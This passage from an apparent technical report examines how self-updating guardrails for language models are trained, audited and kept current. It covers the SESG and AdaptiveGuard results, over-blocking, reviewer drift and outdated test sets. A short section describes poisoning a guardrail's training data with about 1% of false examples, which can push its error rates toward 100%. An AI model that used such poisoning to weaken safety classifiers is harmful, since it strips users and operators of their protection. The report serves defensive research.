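Learning about other threats barely helped with gambling. Version 0 missed 57% of the harmful gambling texts and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones. Version 4 missed 1.1% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. The later scores stayed high because each round was a form of joint training.

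Sangfor built its test sets partly from mistakes that the deployed guardrail had made, which probably makes version 0 look worse than it was on ordinary traffic. On three further test sets, which reproduce published attacks and contain only harmful items, version 6 had F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. Without harmless items there can be no false positives, so F1 equals 2r / (1 + r), where r is the share of harmful items caught. The guardrail therefore caught about 89%, 94% and 86% of them, which is good but less impressive than the F1 scores.

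The release rule compares each version only with the one before, so the score on an old threat could fall 4 points in every round without ever blocking a release. That didn't happen here, but comparing with the best past score would prevent it. The rule also doesn't cover general benchmarks. On one of them, F1 fell from 77.8 to 73.8 when SESG added gambling, then recovered to 76.8 by version 6.

### When the novelty trigger never fires

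AdaptiveGuard, the guardrail that Yang and colleagues designed to learn from unfamiliar prompts, depends on its novelty trigger. In their own tests, the trigger flagged 95.5% of the prompts that used one of ten unfamiliar forms of attack, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. But all ten forms disguised familiar kinds of harm.

Sangfor tested AdaptiveGuard on its six new threats. AdaptiveGuard's trigger, which marks unfamiliar examples, never fired on false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice because both looked like ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard's F1 was 18.8 on the first and 70.1 on the second, while SESG's final version scored above 99 on both. The trigger did fire on the other four threats, including gambling, but it marked only 20% to 60% of the examples. To compensate, Sangfor trained AdaptiveGuard on SESG's whole batch for each of those four threats, but its F1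 on gambling was still only 86.4.

This comparison is better evidence for having people confirm failures than for SESG's novelty score. Sangfor doesn't report whether that score would have flagged the two harms that AdaptiveGuard's trigger missed.

AdaptiveGuard has the advantage of needing only small updates. Yang and colleagues found that its F1 on ordinary prompts was 5 points lower when training changed all the weights instead. They also updated a single copy of the guardrail on all ten attacks in turn, and it caught every test prompt. But they tested each attack right after training on it, so this result doesn't show whether the guardrail still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth.

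### Over-blocking and missed harm

A stale guardrail can fail in either direction. Before the updates, Sangfor's guardrail let most gambling advice through, but it blocked two-thirds of harmless role-play. SESG's third step tries to correct whichever error is more common, and Sangfor tested this by changing which of the 4,000 examples it kept:

| Threat and examples kept | Number | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | F1 |
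|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gambling**, before training | – | 42.6% | 17.8% | 52.4 |
| All examples | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.3 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.1 |
| Hard, plus easy ones mainly from the weaker side | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.0 |
| Hard, plus easy ones mainly from the stronger side | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6 |
| **Role-play**, before training | – | 97.4% | 66.9% | 84.1 |
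| All examples | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% | 98.5 |
| Hard examples only | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% | about 93.6 |
| Hard, plus easy ones mainly from the weaker side | 2,368 | 95.3% | 1.4% | 97.3 |
| Hard, plus easy ones mainly from the stronger side | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.4 |

(For role-play with hard examples only, the paper gives an F1 of 89.4, the same number as the share caught. The two error rates imply about 93.6.)

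The weaker side is the label the guardrail gets wrong more often. For gambling, most of the hard examples were harmful ones it had missed. Training on hard examples alone made it catch far more gambling advice, but it still flagged 8.8% of harmless texts about gambling. Adding easy harmless examples reduced this to 1.5%. For role-play, most of the hard examples were harmless ones it had blocked. Training on those alone nearly eliminated the over-blocking, but the guardrail then missed about one in ten harmful prompts. Adding easy harmful examples restored most of its lost ability to catch them.

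The side the easy examples came from mattered a lot for gambling and much less for role-play. Using all 4,000 examples worked about as well as using SESG's selection, so the selection's main benefit is a smaller training set. This saving grows over time because every later round trains on the same examples again.

### False reports and poisoned data

Anyone who can influence the training data may be able to weaken the guardrail. Spammers did this to Gmail by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Self-updating guardrails for language models have the same weakness. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning about 1% of one such guardrail's training data could raise its false positive rate on targeted harmless prompts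 as high as 100%, or its false negative rate as high as 96%.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, so that a few determined members can't dominate the data. Operators should also compare the old and new models on the same traffic before switching, and require the new one to pass a fixed set of carefully labelled examples. If the forum's two filters disagree on 1% of 5,000 daily posts, moderators only have to read those 50 posts a day to see which filter is right more often, though this won't reveal posts that both filters get wrong.

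SESG keeps human confirmation partly to make the system harder to poison, much as LiSA requires several reports before it uses a rule. The SESG paper doesn't report any tests against deliberate poisoning.

### Reviewers change too

An audit compares the guardrail's decisions with those of reviewers, so a change in how the reviewers judge can look like a change in the guardrail or in the traffic. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine people labelling simple images who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of a session to the second.

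For rare harms, even a tiny change in a labeller's false positive rate matters. Dobi and colleagues give the formula

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence),

where r is the share of violations the labeller catches and f is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Suppose true prevalence is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. Measured prevalence is then 0.19%. If f rises to 0.2%, measured prevalence rises to 0.29%, although nothing on the platform has changed. When an alert goes off, Pinterest therefore labels the same items again and has experts check the violations that affect the estimate most.

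Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compares models with a single human reviewer on adult content that experts had labelled. With one prompt, GPT-5's accuracy was 0.9 points higher than the reviewer's, but its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher. With a prompt written to minimise false positives, its false positive rate was 0.5 points lower than the reviewer's, but it caught 10.3 points less of the violating content. An operator that changes the prompt or the model between two audits could easily mistake the resulting difference for drift.

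Operators can also account for changes in reviewers' accuracy when deciding who should label what. Mou and colleagues trained a system to assign each tweet to either a hate speech classifier or a person, based partly on that person's recent accuracy. Overall accuracy was 0.9 to 1.35 points higher than with a system that ignored changes over time, but Mou and colleagues have tested the method only with simulated reviewers.

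Another safeguard is to have two people label some items independently. *Case as Judge* did this for a random 10% of the labels in its initial library and accepted a batch only when agreement exceeded 95%. This standard is weaker than it sounds when harm is rare, because two reviewers who each flag a random 2% of posts would agree on about 96% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa is a better check because it corrects for chance agreement.

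### Languages that the models write badly

SESG couldn't handle one threat, an attack in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training. It failed twice and passed the problem to Sangfor's staff. Its developers attribute the failure to the language models that write the training data, which are weak in such languages. Generating more examples would not help, because they would have the same faults. An operator in this position needs real examples and reviewers who speak the language.

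Zulu prompts were also among the harder ones for AdaptiveGuard to catch. When Yang and colleagues used early stopping in training, it caught 92% of those prompts and 100% of the prompts from eight of the other nine attacks.

### Test sets go out of date

A release test covers only the threats in its test set, and a small set gives only a rough estimate of how well the guardrail handles even those. Sangfor's test for dangerous safety advice contains only 56 harmless items. A guardrail could flag none of them and still wrongly flag about 5% of such items overall.

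Tian and colleagues describe how Pinterest keeps its expert-labelled set current. Each release adds new items, and a model helps choose items unlike those already in the set. Pinterest also runs two checks on the language model that labels its daily samples. If the labeller does worse on the newest items, the content has probably changed. If the same labeller and prompt do worse on an old, fixed version of the set, the cause is probably technical, such as a software bug.

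When Pinterest revises a policy, experts relabel the existing set, and comparing the old and new labels shows which decisions have changed. Pinterest then scores every labeller against the new labels alone. This overall score can hide a loss on rules that stayed the same if the labeller gains more on the revised rules, although Tian and colleagues argue that any such loss would lower the score. In the earlier archive of 10,000 posts, a revision changed 300 labels. If an updated filter got all 300 right but made 200 new mistakes on the other 9,700, it would still score higher than a filter that perfectly followed the old rule. Scoring the changed and unchanged items separately would reveal the new mistakes without further labelling.
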